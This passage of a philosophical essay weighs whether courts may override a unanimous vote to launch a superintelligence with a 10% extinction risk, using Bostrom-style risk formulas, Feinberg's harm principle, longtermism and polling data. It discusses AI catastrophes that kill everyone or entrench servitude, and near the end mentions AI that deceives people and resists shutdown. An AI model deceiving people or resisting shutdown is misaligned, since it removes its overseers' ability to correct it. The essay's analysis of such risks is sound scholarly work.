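But Finneron-Burns notices an ambiguity in what we are supposed to cherish. If it is individual humans, we could cherish each of them and still let the species die out, because cherishing them would give us no reason to create more. Frick has told her that he does not intend this. If it is humanity as a whole, we do have to create more people, because humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest. You can care about a forest without wanting more forests, but to preserve it you will have to plant new trees.

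The forest analogy seems to help Frick's argument as much as it hurts it, since it shows how caring about the whole can give us a reason to create new members. It also shows that this reason has little to do with the number of people. A forest that loses most of its trees may still be a forest. Similarly, if a catastrophe killed seven billion people and left a thriving civilisation of one billion, humanity's final value might be intact, and the objection to the catastrophe would have to rest on what it did to the people it killed.

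Frick, too, wants humanity to flourish, and sees no point in ensuring that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns tests this idea with cases in which the species survives but loses something important. In one, a few survivors can feed themselves and have children but will never rebuild. In another, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. In a third, a virus removes people's ability to reason, or they become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. She thinks humanity has ended in all these cases, even though humans still exist.

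Dependence on technology should worry the judges even if the launch goes well. Suppose a superintelligence cures every disease and does all the hard thinking, and after three centuries hardly anyone can follow an argument or write a song. The voters would have counted this as a success, since nobody died and everybody was comfortable. Someone who values humanity for its capacities might think that most of what mattered had been lost. So final value can be a reason to object to some of the outcomes in the 90% as well as to the 10%. Waiting twenty years would be a good way to act on that reason only if people used the time to make such an outcome less likely.

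If humanity is valuable because it can reason, make art and respond to moral reasons, then machines that did these things might be just as valuable. A launch that killed everyone but left behind conscious, cultured machines would then destroy much less of what Frick values than a launch that left only dead matter. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", a definition under which intelligent machines could continue humanity after the last human died. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

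Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams. She argues that it can matter to us whether humans or machines write the symphonies, because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even if it may not matter from the point of view of the universe. She therefore includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, along with reason, culture and flourishing.

This feeling is natural, but it weakens the case for stopping the vote. If human survival matters because it matters to humans, then all the adults who have this attachment have decided that the launch is worth the risk to it. The judges could point out that the voters still care about their own kind, as a parent still cares about the family home after agreeing to mortgage it, but they can hardly tell the voters that their attachment forbids the risk. A defender of final value who wants to overrule the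 voters needs that value to be independent of what they feel, and then the machines are a serious rival to humans as bearers of it.

Torres describes several other losses that don't depend on counting lives. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for their actions, so the moral universe would disappear with us. Other writers point to unfinished business, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe or a lasting world peace. On this last view, when the work gets done matters less than whether it ever does. Waiting would therefore look attractive if it raised humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%, provided nothing else killed everyone in the meantime. But giving so little weight to dates also makes the view hard to accept as a ground for coercion, because the judges would be asking dying people to give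 up their chance of a cure so that someone could eventually complete this work.

Finneron-Burns raises this conflict herself, using climate change as her example. We could make humanity last longer by consuming much less, but if the cuts were severe enough, living people would suffer for the sake of the species. She is not sure that any value of humanity outweighs that suffering. Nobody has a way to measure one against the other. Most of us would let a great cathedral burn to save one child inside it, which suggests that saving a life usually matters more than preserving something of final value. But humanity may be worth more than its buildings, and without humanity there would be no people to appreciate them.

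### What the living may owe to the dead

In a 2020 article on obligations to the past, Kaczmarek and Beard make an argument that seems to apply directly to the vote. They consider a humanity that unanimously decides to cause its own extinction. They argue that this would wrong the earlier people who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, because extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

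In this argument, unlike in the appeal to final value, extinction does have victims, and the dead certainly haven't consented. Torres recounts that Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear war, similarly believed that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would remember them and it would be as though they had never lived.

But some of these sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. The people who worked to eradicate smallpox wanted to spare later generations from it, and they have spared several. If humanity ended next year, it would be strange to say they had wasted their efforts. Finneron-Burns raises a similar question when she asks what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If it means only that somebody benefits, that has already happened, but if people must go on benefiting for as long as possible, the dead have a much larger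 claim on us, and it is less clear why we should accept that claim.

She also doubts that a debt to the dead could outweigh the autonomy of the living. If parents work nights for years to send their daughter to medical school, the daughter owes them gratitude, and perhaps careful thought before she gives up medicine for pottery, but she doesn't owe them her career. Extinction is a much greater rejection of past sacrifices than a change of career. But the voters hope to live for centuries without disease, as many of their ancestors would have wanted, so they aren't rejecting what those ancestors worked for. A nurse who died of cholera while treating others might well have voted with them.

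The wishes of the dead may give the voters a reason to be careful, but it would be hard to justify a twenty-year ban with them. We would have to know what billions of dead people wanted, and assume that they would have preferred a better chance for people in the distant future to a cure for their own great-grandchildren.

### Projects that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we now do. A researcher might see little point in starting work on a treatment that will take fifty years, and someone who had hoped to found a school might not bother. Our projects depend more than we usually notice on there being people after us.

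That gives living people a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't depend on benefits to the unborn. They can also suffer this loss while they are alive. But in the vote, they have considered it and accepted the risk. If the school never opens because the launch kills everyone, its founder has lost something that mattered to her, but she has no more reason to complain than an investor who understood the odds. If the catastrophe is immediate, she won't have time to feel that her work was pointless.

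If humanity took decades to die out, today's children, who haven't consented, would grow up in the world Scheffler describes. But their despair would be part of Going Extinct, so even an equivalence theorist could object to it.

Scheffler makes another point, which consent weakens less. In a passage that Torres quotes, he says there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. People who love singing or friendship want it to continue, not just to have enough of it for themselves. When they imagine the end of humanity, part of what shocks them is that all the things they value would end at once. If that is right, the voters' own values commit them to caring about something beyond their own lives.

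The judges could remind the voters of this before the vote. The point is harder to use afterwards, because people can want a thing to last and still risk it for the sake of something else, as they do when they move an old painting to a museum where more visitors can see it. If the judges insist that the singing and the friendship ought to last whatever the voters decide, they are no longer relying on what the voters value and are appealing to final value again.

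### Coercion on behalf of nobody

Suppose the judges are convinced that humanity has final value and that the voters are wrong to risk it. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, explains why a liberal in Mill's tradition would still object to the judges blocking the launch. He distinguishes grievance evils, which give a particular person grounds for resentment, from free-floating evils, which wrong nobody in particular. He doubts that any example of a free-floating evil would convince everyone, but he offers as possible examples pandering to other people's debased tastes for profit and defaming the long dead.

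Feinberg's liberal can agree that such acts are immoral, but he denies that the criminal law should forbid them. In his view, the law's purpose is to protect people's rights, and nobody needs protection from a free-floating evil. The opposing view, legal moralism, holds that the law may sometimes prohibit an act because it is inherently immoral, even if it causes no harm or offence to anyone who hasn't consented. If everyone at risk were an adult who had agreed to the risk, human extinction would be the largest free-floating evil imaginable, and banning the risk for that reason would be legal moralism.

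Feinberg is writing about punishment, which condemns people as well as restraining them. The judges could block the launch without condemning anyone, which makes their order easier to defend than a prison sentence. But Mill objected to every kind of compulsion, and an order that keeps a dying woman from her only hope of a cure is compulsion even if it does not condemn her.

Legal moralists are less eager to ban things than this may suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* objects that Feinberg's harm principle takes account of whether a law would work and what it would sacrifice, but his formulation of legal moralism leaves these questions out, although they are central to legal moralists' thinking. James Fitzjames Stephen, who attacked Mill in 1873, thought it would be absurdly expensive to prosecute people for ingratitude, and made an exception only for vices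 that everyone found monstrous. A legal moralist could likewise believe that the launch is wrong but that preventing it would not justify 1.2 billion deaths.

If the judges want to act for the sake of humanity itself, they could widen the harm principle, whose structure allows this. According to *Harm Principles*, Feinberg starts with a presumption in favour of liberty and treats preventing harm to others as one kind of reason that can rebut it, though other conditions must also hold before coercion is permissible. His liberal already accepts preventing offence as another such reason. The judges could add preventing human extinction and no other reason.

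Many people have already widened the harm principle for things much less important than preventing extinction. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* discusses perfectionists, who want the state to encourage flourishing lives, for instance by funding the arts or taxing gambling. Critics object that such policies restrict choices that harm nobody else. Someone who is happy for taxpayers to support an opera house can't consistently say that the state may use compulsion only to prevent harm. But the opera costs each taxpayer only a few pounds, while many voters would die because of the wait, and accepting a little coercion for something valuable doesn't commit anyone to accepting an unlimited amount.

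A wider principle also needs a limit. Suppose birth rates fall so low that humanity will die out in five hundred years. If the state may use force to prevent extinction, it might also be allowed to make people have children, which nearly everyone would reject. The judges could try to avoid this by letting the state forbid acts that destroy humanity but never order anyone to continue it. Similarly, a law can forbid you to demolish a medieval chapel without requiring you to build one. This limit would still permit a ban on the launch. It is less clear whether it would permit a ban on Glover's drug, because taking a drug that makes you infertile looks more like declining to have children than like destroying anything.

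The judges could decide that the principle does not apply to decisions on this scale, instead of widening it. Mill valued liberty partly because people who try different ways of living can learn from one another's successes and failures. If an experiment kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. So one of his main reasons for leaving people alone is much weaker here than it would be for a man who wants to live on raw meat.

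Patrick Devlin, who defended legal moralism in a 1958 lecture, compared immorality to treason because he thought both could make a society disintegrate. Feinberg expects most readers to find that idea indefensible, at least for the private conduct Devlin had in mind. In the vote, the danger to society is real. But we normally protect a society for the sake of its members, and here the adult members have all accepted the danger. To protect it against their wishes, the judges would again have to say that it is worth preserving for its own sake. They would also set a precedent that a principle of liberty lapses when the stakes are high enough, and governments tend to exaggerate the stakes.

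The remaining choice is to let the vote stand. The judges could publish their objections, plead with the voters and ask for another vote, all of which Mill would allow. They could still think extinction matters, because Feinberg's liberal can think an act deeply wrong and yet deny that the law may prevent it. An equivalence theorist could accept this without difficulty. Anyone else would have to accept that if every adult agreed to painless extinction, and no child was affected, nobody would have the right to stop them.

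I suspect many people who accept this in theory would find it very hard to accept on the morning of the launch. They might try to combine their reasons. The vote does put children at risk, so the harm principle gives the judges a ground for considering coercion, and they might then count the value of humanity as a further reason for it. Feinberg's view of sentencing suggests an objection. He imagines two jaywalkers, one hurrying to the dentist and the other following a woman to ogle her discreetly. The judge fines the first man $10 and gives the second a $100 fine and thirty days in jail. Feinberg thinks this is illegitimate because, if the law may not punish discreet ogling by itself, a judge may not use jaywalking as an excuse to punish it.

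The same could be true of a court that used the children as an excuse to protect the value of humanity. But regulation differs from punishment in this respect. If a factory's mercury is poisoning swimmers, a government that bans the discharge can surely give some weight to the rare orchids downstream, even if it could not have closed the factory for the orchids alone. The judges could similarly give weight to humanity's value, for instance when choosing between two safety plans that protect children equally well. If concern for the children alone would have led them to allow the launch, and they block it only because of humanity's value, they are legal moralists and should defend their order as such.

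## Calculating how much future people change the acceptable risk

If the judges want to give weight to humanity's future, they need a way to compare it with the lives that would be lost to a twenty-year wait. Nobody can do this precisely, but a rough calculation can show which assumptions matter and how extreme they would have to be to change the answer. The easiest starting point is people now alive, because Bostrom has already done that part of the calculation.

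### Living people alone

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, which is about 73. He then supposes that a superintelligence would find ways to keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old in a rich country. People would then have a 0.07% chance of dying each year and would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average.

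Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. A living person has a life expectancy of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years with an immediate launch and 40 years if nobody ever launches. Launching immediately raises their life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The figure is so high because the potential gain in lifespan is so large. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each year of life 3% less than the year before, the limit for 1,400-year lives would fall to about 44%. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to die now or double their remaining lifespan, and Bostrom's later models allow for this caution too.

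In the vote, however, the alternative to launching now is launching later. Suppose people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a yearly rate *r*. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that living people should wait only until the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The numerator is the yearly mortality that a successful launch would remove, so the more people are dying, the more risk it makes sense to accept. Faster safety research increases the denominator, which justifies waiting for a lower risk. In the vote, *m*₀ is 2.5% (one in 40), *m*₁ is 0.07%, and *r* is about 3.5%, the rate that halves a risk in twenty years, so the formula gives an acceptable risk of 41%. The risk in the vote is already down to 10%, so the average voter does best if the engineers launch at once.

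These sums leave out everyone who is not yet alive. Bostrom says in a note to the online version that he had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective as well, but left this out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and might never do it. In a reply to readers, he said that he would not defend the narrower perspective as correct all things considered. But he thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, and that it was useful to work out each component's implications separately.

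Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that researchers are responsible for what they publish now and what they postpone, especially if the future they postpone it to might never come. One commenter compared the exercise to advising somebody who wants to avoid dying and doesn't care how many strangers are killed. Bostrom answered that governments usually act on an even narrower basis, since they care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. This accurately describes how governments act but doesn't justify it.

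In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says we can also read the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse the second deal, yet it would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, whereas the first would probably leave nobody. If later generations count at all, the first deal is in that respect even worse than the second, and the simplest model leaves this difference out.

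### Adding the people who come later

Let *W* be the number of years that future people will live if humanity survives, divided by the number of people now alive, and reduced to the extent that we think a future person's year should count for less than a present person's. Someone who thinks that people who never exist give us no reason to act can set *W* at or near zero. Others might set it low because they think such people have weaker claims, or because they doubt that humanity will last long.

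Suppose for now that humanity would be safe without AI, and that AI would not change how good future lives are. Launching now is then worth (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *W*) years per living person, and never launching is worth 40 + *W*. Launching is better only if:

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *W*)

When *W* is zero, this gives 97% again. As *W* grows, the acceptable risk falls.

A century of births at roughly today's rate would produce 13 billion people. If they live 73 years each, that comes to 119 years of life for each of the eight billion people now alive. Even if all those years count fully, the limit on acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 90%, because 119 years is small compared with the 1,360 years a living person stands to gain from a successful launch. Future births matter much more when that gain is smaller. If AI added only 20 years to each living person's life, the same century of births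 would cut the limit from 33% to 11%.

But humanity might last far longer than a century. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom, based on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that there will be 10¹⁴ more people if humanity lasts another million years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, and that there could be 10⁴⁵ if conscious digital minds spread across the Milky Way. The table applies the formula to these numbers, assuming that every life lasts 73 years.

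| Future lives | Highest acceptable risk if each future year counts fully | Weight on each future year that makes the limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **13 billion** (a century of births) | 90% | Even full weight is not enough |
| **10¹⁴** (a million years on Earth) | 1 in 670 | 1/75 |
| **10¹⁶** (Bostrom's estimate for Earth) | 1 in 67,000 | 1/7,500 |
| **10⁴⁵** (digital minds across the galaxy) | About 1 in 7 × 10³³ | About 1 in 7 × 10³² |

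All these inputs are illustrative, and changing them can produce almost any limit between zero and 97%. The formula is still useful because the judges can use it to see what they would have to believe to accept a given limit. For example, if 10¹⁶ people are still to come, a limit of 10% requires a year of a future person's life to count 1/7,500 as much as a year of life for someone alive today. At that weight, a whole future life matters as much as three and a half days of a living person's life. Even people who think they care very little about the distant future may give it more weight than that.

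Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development largely because it could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of living people. He observes that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks why a policy's supporters are ignoring the next few billion years. He also objects that counting those years makes living people "a rounding error".

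The formula supports his objection if future years count fully, because 10¹⁶ future lives come to 91 million years per living person, compared with the 1,400 years that person might live. The objection is weaker if future years get a weight of 1/7,500, because living people's years then make up about a tenth of everything at stake, even though living people are a minute fraction of all the people. A critic can reasonably ask where that weight comes from, but someone who gives future people no weight has to answer the same question.

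### Delay and a permanent ban

The formula assumes that future people could lose everything in a failed launch but would gain nothing from a successful one. That can't be right, because a cure for dementia would help people born in 2150 as much as people alive now.

Suppose a successful launch would make future lives twice as valuable. Launching now is then worth (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + 2*W*). At a risk of 50%, this is 700 + *W*, compared with 40 + *W* for never launching, so launching is better than a permanent ban however much weight we give to future people. If AI would multiply the value of future lives by *G*, the highest acceptable risk approaches 1 − 1/*G* as *W* grows. That is about 9% if AI would make those lives 10% more valuable. It is about 95% if AI would let future people live for 1,400 years instead of 73 and each extra year were equally valuable.

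A permanent ban would also leave humanity exposed to background extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out from causes other than AI while AI is held back. If this risk were a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for another thousand years on average. With today's birth rates and lifespans, *W* would then be about 1,200 under a ban, however many people the galaxy could hold. If only superintelligence could remove this risk, a permanent ban would give up nearly all of the enormous future that was supposed to justify it.

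Nobody knows how large the background risk is. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on how long our species has already survived, that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years if it faced only natural risks. A risk of 0.1% a year is almost ninety times higher than that implies, so most of it would have to come from human inventions such as engineered diseases. People might find ways to control those dangers without superintelligence, in which case a ban would do less harm.

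Supporters of restrictions often want a delay rather than a permanent ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed adequate safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they propose a treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence to be built eventually.

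If the judges cared only about whether humanity survived, they could use the same formula, replacing the death rate with the background extinction risk and assuming that a successful launch would reduce that risk to zero. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety research that halves the danger from AI every twenty years, they should launch once that danger falls to 2.8%. Starting from 10%, this would take about 37 years. So even judges who ignored everyone now alive would eventually accept some risk of extinction, because another year of waiting would then add more risk than the research would remove.

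The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar number less formally. Häggström reports that Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI, and put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The *x* in these formulas therefore has to cover the whole path to superintelligence.

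### The sum for the vote

If the engineers launch now, living people have a 90% chance of surviving, so they can expect 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years on average. (This section's averages include children, who would gain more than most people from waiting.)

If the judges impose the wait, one person in 40 dies each year from ordinary causes, and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year. About 59% of people now alive can expect to see the launch, and each of them then has a 95% chance of surviving it. People now alive therefore live an average of 15.6 years during the wait and 790.7 years after the launch, or about 806 in total.

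Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if the engineers launch now. If they wait, it has a 98% chance of lasting until the launch and a 95% chance of surviving it, or 93.1% overall. The background risk reduces the gain the judges hoped for from 5 percentage points to 3.1.

So by waiting, the average living person loses about 454 years, and humanity's chance of survival rises by 3.1 percentage points. Waiting is worth it if 0.031 × *W* is greater than 454, which means *W* must be above about 14,500. If future people's years count fully, roughly 12,300 years of births at today's rate would be enough. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, a year of a future person's life has to count for at least 1/63 as much as a year of a living person's. If 10¹⁶ are still to come, it has to count for at least about 1/6,300 as much.

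Humans have already existed for more than 200,000 years, so it is reasonable to hope for another 12,300. But the result is very sensitive to the background risk.

| Background extinction risk per year | Years a living person can expect from waiting | Humanity's chance of survival if it waits | *W* needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 822 | 95.0% | 8,750 |
| **0.1%** | 806 | 93.1% | 14,500 |
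| **0.2%** | 791 | 91.3% | 36,800 |
| **0.3%** | 775 | 89.5% | No amount is enough |

Above about 0.27% a year, the wait makes extinction more likely. The judges would then deprive each living person of hundreds of years of life and also make future generations less likely to exist.

The future also has to be long enough for *W* to reach the required size. If a successful launch left the background risk at 0.1% a year, humanity would still last only about a thousand years on average. *W* would then be too small to justify the wait, unless people born after the launch also lived for centuries.

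Other changes favour waiting. If AI would double the value of future lives, the required *W* falls by half, to about 7,300. This benefit weakened the case for a permanent ban, but it strengthens the case for a delay, because future people would still receive it after a successful late launch and the delay makes them more likely to exist. The required *W* would also fall to about 7,300 if better medicine halved ordinary death rates during the twenty-year wait. Some readers complained that Bostrom had neglected the possibility of extending lives without superintelligence, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays.

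How long AI would let people live matters more than either of these. If people alive after a successful launch could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, waiting would be better once *W* reached 145. That is about 122 years of births at full weight, so the judges would hardly need to think about the distant future.

A shorter wait might be better still. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after engineers have a finished system to test, and in many of his models the best policy is to pause at that point for between a few months and a few years. Suppose that the first two years of research would reduce the risk in the vote from 10% to 6%. With a two-year pause, the average living person would lose only about 9 years, and humanity would have a 93.8% chance of survival, slightly better than with the full twenty-year wait. *W* would have to be only about 230, a little under two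 centuries of births. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the judges should ask how quickly the risk would fall before they decide how much future people matter.

All these calculations assume that extinction is the worst possible result. A commenter on Bostrom's paper who uses the name cousin_it objected that AI could leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, particularly if a few powerful people made it obey only them. Suppose the lives in such a world were as bad as the lives in a good future would be good. Future people would then count for −*W* instead of *W*, a loss of 2*W*, while extinction loses only *W*. Counting only later generations, a 5% risk of that outcome is as bad as a 10% risk of extinction. Another commenter replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines did everything better. That is a reason to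 expect less forced labour, but people who enjoy dominating others might still keep servants.

### If AI successors count as future people

Conscious machines that outlive humanity could also change these calculations, because they might count as future people if they had good lives. This is why some defenders of faster development think that extinction by AI would be a smaller loss to the future than an asteroid that killed everyone. Greaves and MacAskill include such machines in principle, since they use "human" to cover any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological.

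Let *s* be the value of this AI civilisation as a fraction of the human future it replaces. In the comparison between launching now and never launching, the limit becomes:

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + (1 − *s*) × *W*)

If *s* is 1, future people don't affect the calculation, and the limit returns to 97%. The launch could still kill eight billion people, but it would not threaten the value of the long-term future.

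A failed launch might leave AI successors, but an engineered disease that wiped out humanity during the wait would not. When *s* is 0.5, this difference raises the *W* needed to justify a vote to wait from 14,500 to about 80,000. When *s* is above about 0.61, no *W* is large enough, and caring more about the future becomes a reason to launch now.

One reply is that *s* is probably low. AI systems might not be conscious, and even if they were, systems that had just killed eight billion people might have no interest in creating good lives. They might fill the galaxy with factories, or with minds that suffered, which could make *s* negative. Human parents pass on their genes and much of their culture, so each generation shares many of the previous one's values. AI systems learn from human writing and may pick up some of those values, but this is much less certain.

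Defenders of the argument answer that it is prejudice to assume, without evidence, that AI lives would be worse than human ones. They are right that being made of silicon does not by itself make a life count for less. But if digital minds can have good lives, people who survived a successful launch could create them too, and the future would contain both humans and digital minds. So *s* is close to 1 only if an AI civilisation that began by killing everyone would be nearly as good as that combined future.

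Judges who are unsure of *s* can average over the possibilities. If they think there is a 20% chance that the successors' lives would be as valuable as the human future and an 80% chance that they would be worth nothing, *s* is 0.2. The *W* needed to justify waiting then rises to about 21,600, which weakens the case for waiting but does not defeat it. Whatever the value of *s*, the successors' lives would not benefit the children who would die in the launch.

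### Tiny chances of enormous futures

Estimates of the number of future people depend heavily on the most extreme possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total. If a forecast includes that chance, its other scenarios barely affect the total. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge the worry that their argument relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and discuss it separately.

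Häggström notes that whenever he crosses the street, there is a tiny chance that he will set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He guesses that this chance is greater than 1 in 10³⁰. On some estimates of how many people could live across the universe, even a risk that small means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Nobody could live by such calculations, and Häggström compares them to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. He is unwilling to declare a risk forbidden because of an expected value alone.

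This is a good reason to ignore the last row of the first table, but it is a weaker objection to waiting. The risks in the vote are 10% and 5%, the sort of odds surgeons and insurers deal with. The case for waiting doesn't need an enormous future either. A 2% chance that humanity lasts another million years on Earth would give a *W* of more than 18,000 at full weight, enough to make waiting better at a background risk of 0.1%. Many people would accept an argument that relies on a 2% chance but might reject one that needs a 0.01% chance of settling the galaxy, and the judges can leave that possibility out.

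### Adding up small claims

The formulas also assume that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one person. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the philosopher Emma Curran describes a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the line, but stopping it will make the passengers late. However many passengers there are, it seems wrong to let the man die to spare them the delay, so perhaps we should not add up their small complaints.

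In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The research would reduce each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, which would save fifty lives on average. But it would improve each person's chances only slightly, while each patient will die without the treatment.

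An AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody, and Arthur is almost certain that the research will make no difference to who lives. He therefore can't honestly tell the patients that he expects to save more lives by letting them die. If the risks were independent, Curran would accept something like the view that fifty deaths matter equally whoever the victims turn out to be, because Arthur could tell the patients that he expected the research to save about fifty other people.

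Curran thinks most attempts to help the distant future give each future person only a very weak claim, because we can rarely change that future with much confidence. Her argument doesn't depend on the non-identity problem, since it applies even if future people have the same sort of claims as we do.

In the vote, however, the wait reduces the average living person's chance of surviving until after a successful launch from 90% to about 56%, a loss of 34 percentage points. It also raises by about three points the chance that there will be a first child born in the year 2200, whoever that is. If we may only compare people one at a time, the living person has a much stronger claim than that child, and the judges should allow the launch.

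Many philosophers take the middle position that we may add up smaller claims if they are not too small compared with the claim on the other side. On Curran's test, a smaller claim is relevant only if someone could permissibly avoid that loss rather than save another person from the larger one. A man who sees a child choking across a road must go to help, even if there is a very small chance of a car hitting him. That risk is therefore not relevant to the child's claim, and we may not add up a million such risks to outweigh it.

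But suppose crossing the road carried a 3% chance of death and would reduce the child's chance of dying by 34 percentage points. Crossing would be brave, but most people would probably think the man could refuse. If so, three percentage points are enough to pass Curran's test, and the judges may add up the claims of everyone born after 2200. Her objection weakens the case for a small donation to AI safety much more than the case for a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by several points.

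This reply works only if we can treat "the first child born in 2200" as someone with a claim to exist, which many contractualists deny. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on charitable giving, concludes that particular possible people have only infinitesimally weak claims to our help, which would be too weak to pass the test.

Another option is to relax the restriction on adding claims. The philosopher Tomi Francis agrees that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a serious one, but argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm to a few. Curran acknowledges that her position would apparently rule out much of what governments spend on preventing natural disasters, and she thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit that spending. She suggests that no consistent theory may be able to permit it and also support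 saving the man on the railway line.

### Whether the calculation is a detour

Häggström, who regards the distant future as a detour, puts the current risk from AI well into double digits. But in Bostrom's model, living people gain from an immediate launch at a risk of 10%, and would still gain at 40%. Anyone who accepts the model's assumptions about long lives and how much people value them needs a reason to wait other than the interests of the average living person. Häggström seems to recognise this, since his first complaint in his reply to Bostrom is that the paper considers only people alive today. He also doubts that most people would risk an AI apocalypse for the chance to live a thousand years, but in the vote every adult has accepted the risk.

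## Checking what living people want for later generations

Real people might not vote as the adults in the vote do. If most real people want humanity to continue and would give something up for it, a government that restricts AI for the sake of later generations is carrying out their wishes. The charge of paternalism does not apply, because the government does not have to assume that people have misjudged their own good.

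This can be true even if people act differently when left to themselves. Fishermen who expect their rivals to overfish may all keep fishing, although they would all prefer a limit on the catch. If they vote for a limit, enforcing it isn't paternalistic. AI companies that would slow down only if their competitors did are in a similar position.

### Polls on superintelligence

Most Americans oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. In September 2026 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Of these, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In an Associated Press poll published that October, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about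 right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults. After reading that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", 64% said that nobody should develop it, at least until it was shown to be safe and controllable. This includes the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

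Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. That may be why headlines from September 2026 seem to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, while Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Above all, people seem to want proof of control before anyone goes ahead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until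 they could demonstrate control.

None of these questions mentions future generations. The closest is one in the 2025 survey, where 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Respondents could give that answer because they feared their own deaths or because they cared about later generations. In the same survey, 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop it, so at least 24% accepted both reasons. Nobody asked respondents to weigh the two against each other, as the adults in the vote have to do.

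Those adults are also fully informed, and better-informed participants worried more. Among participants who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason against superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But participants earned points on the test for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. People who know this are likely to be worried already, so the result is weak evidence that learning more about AI in general makes people more cautious.

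### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

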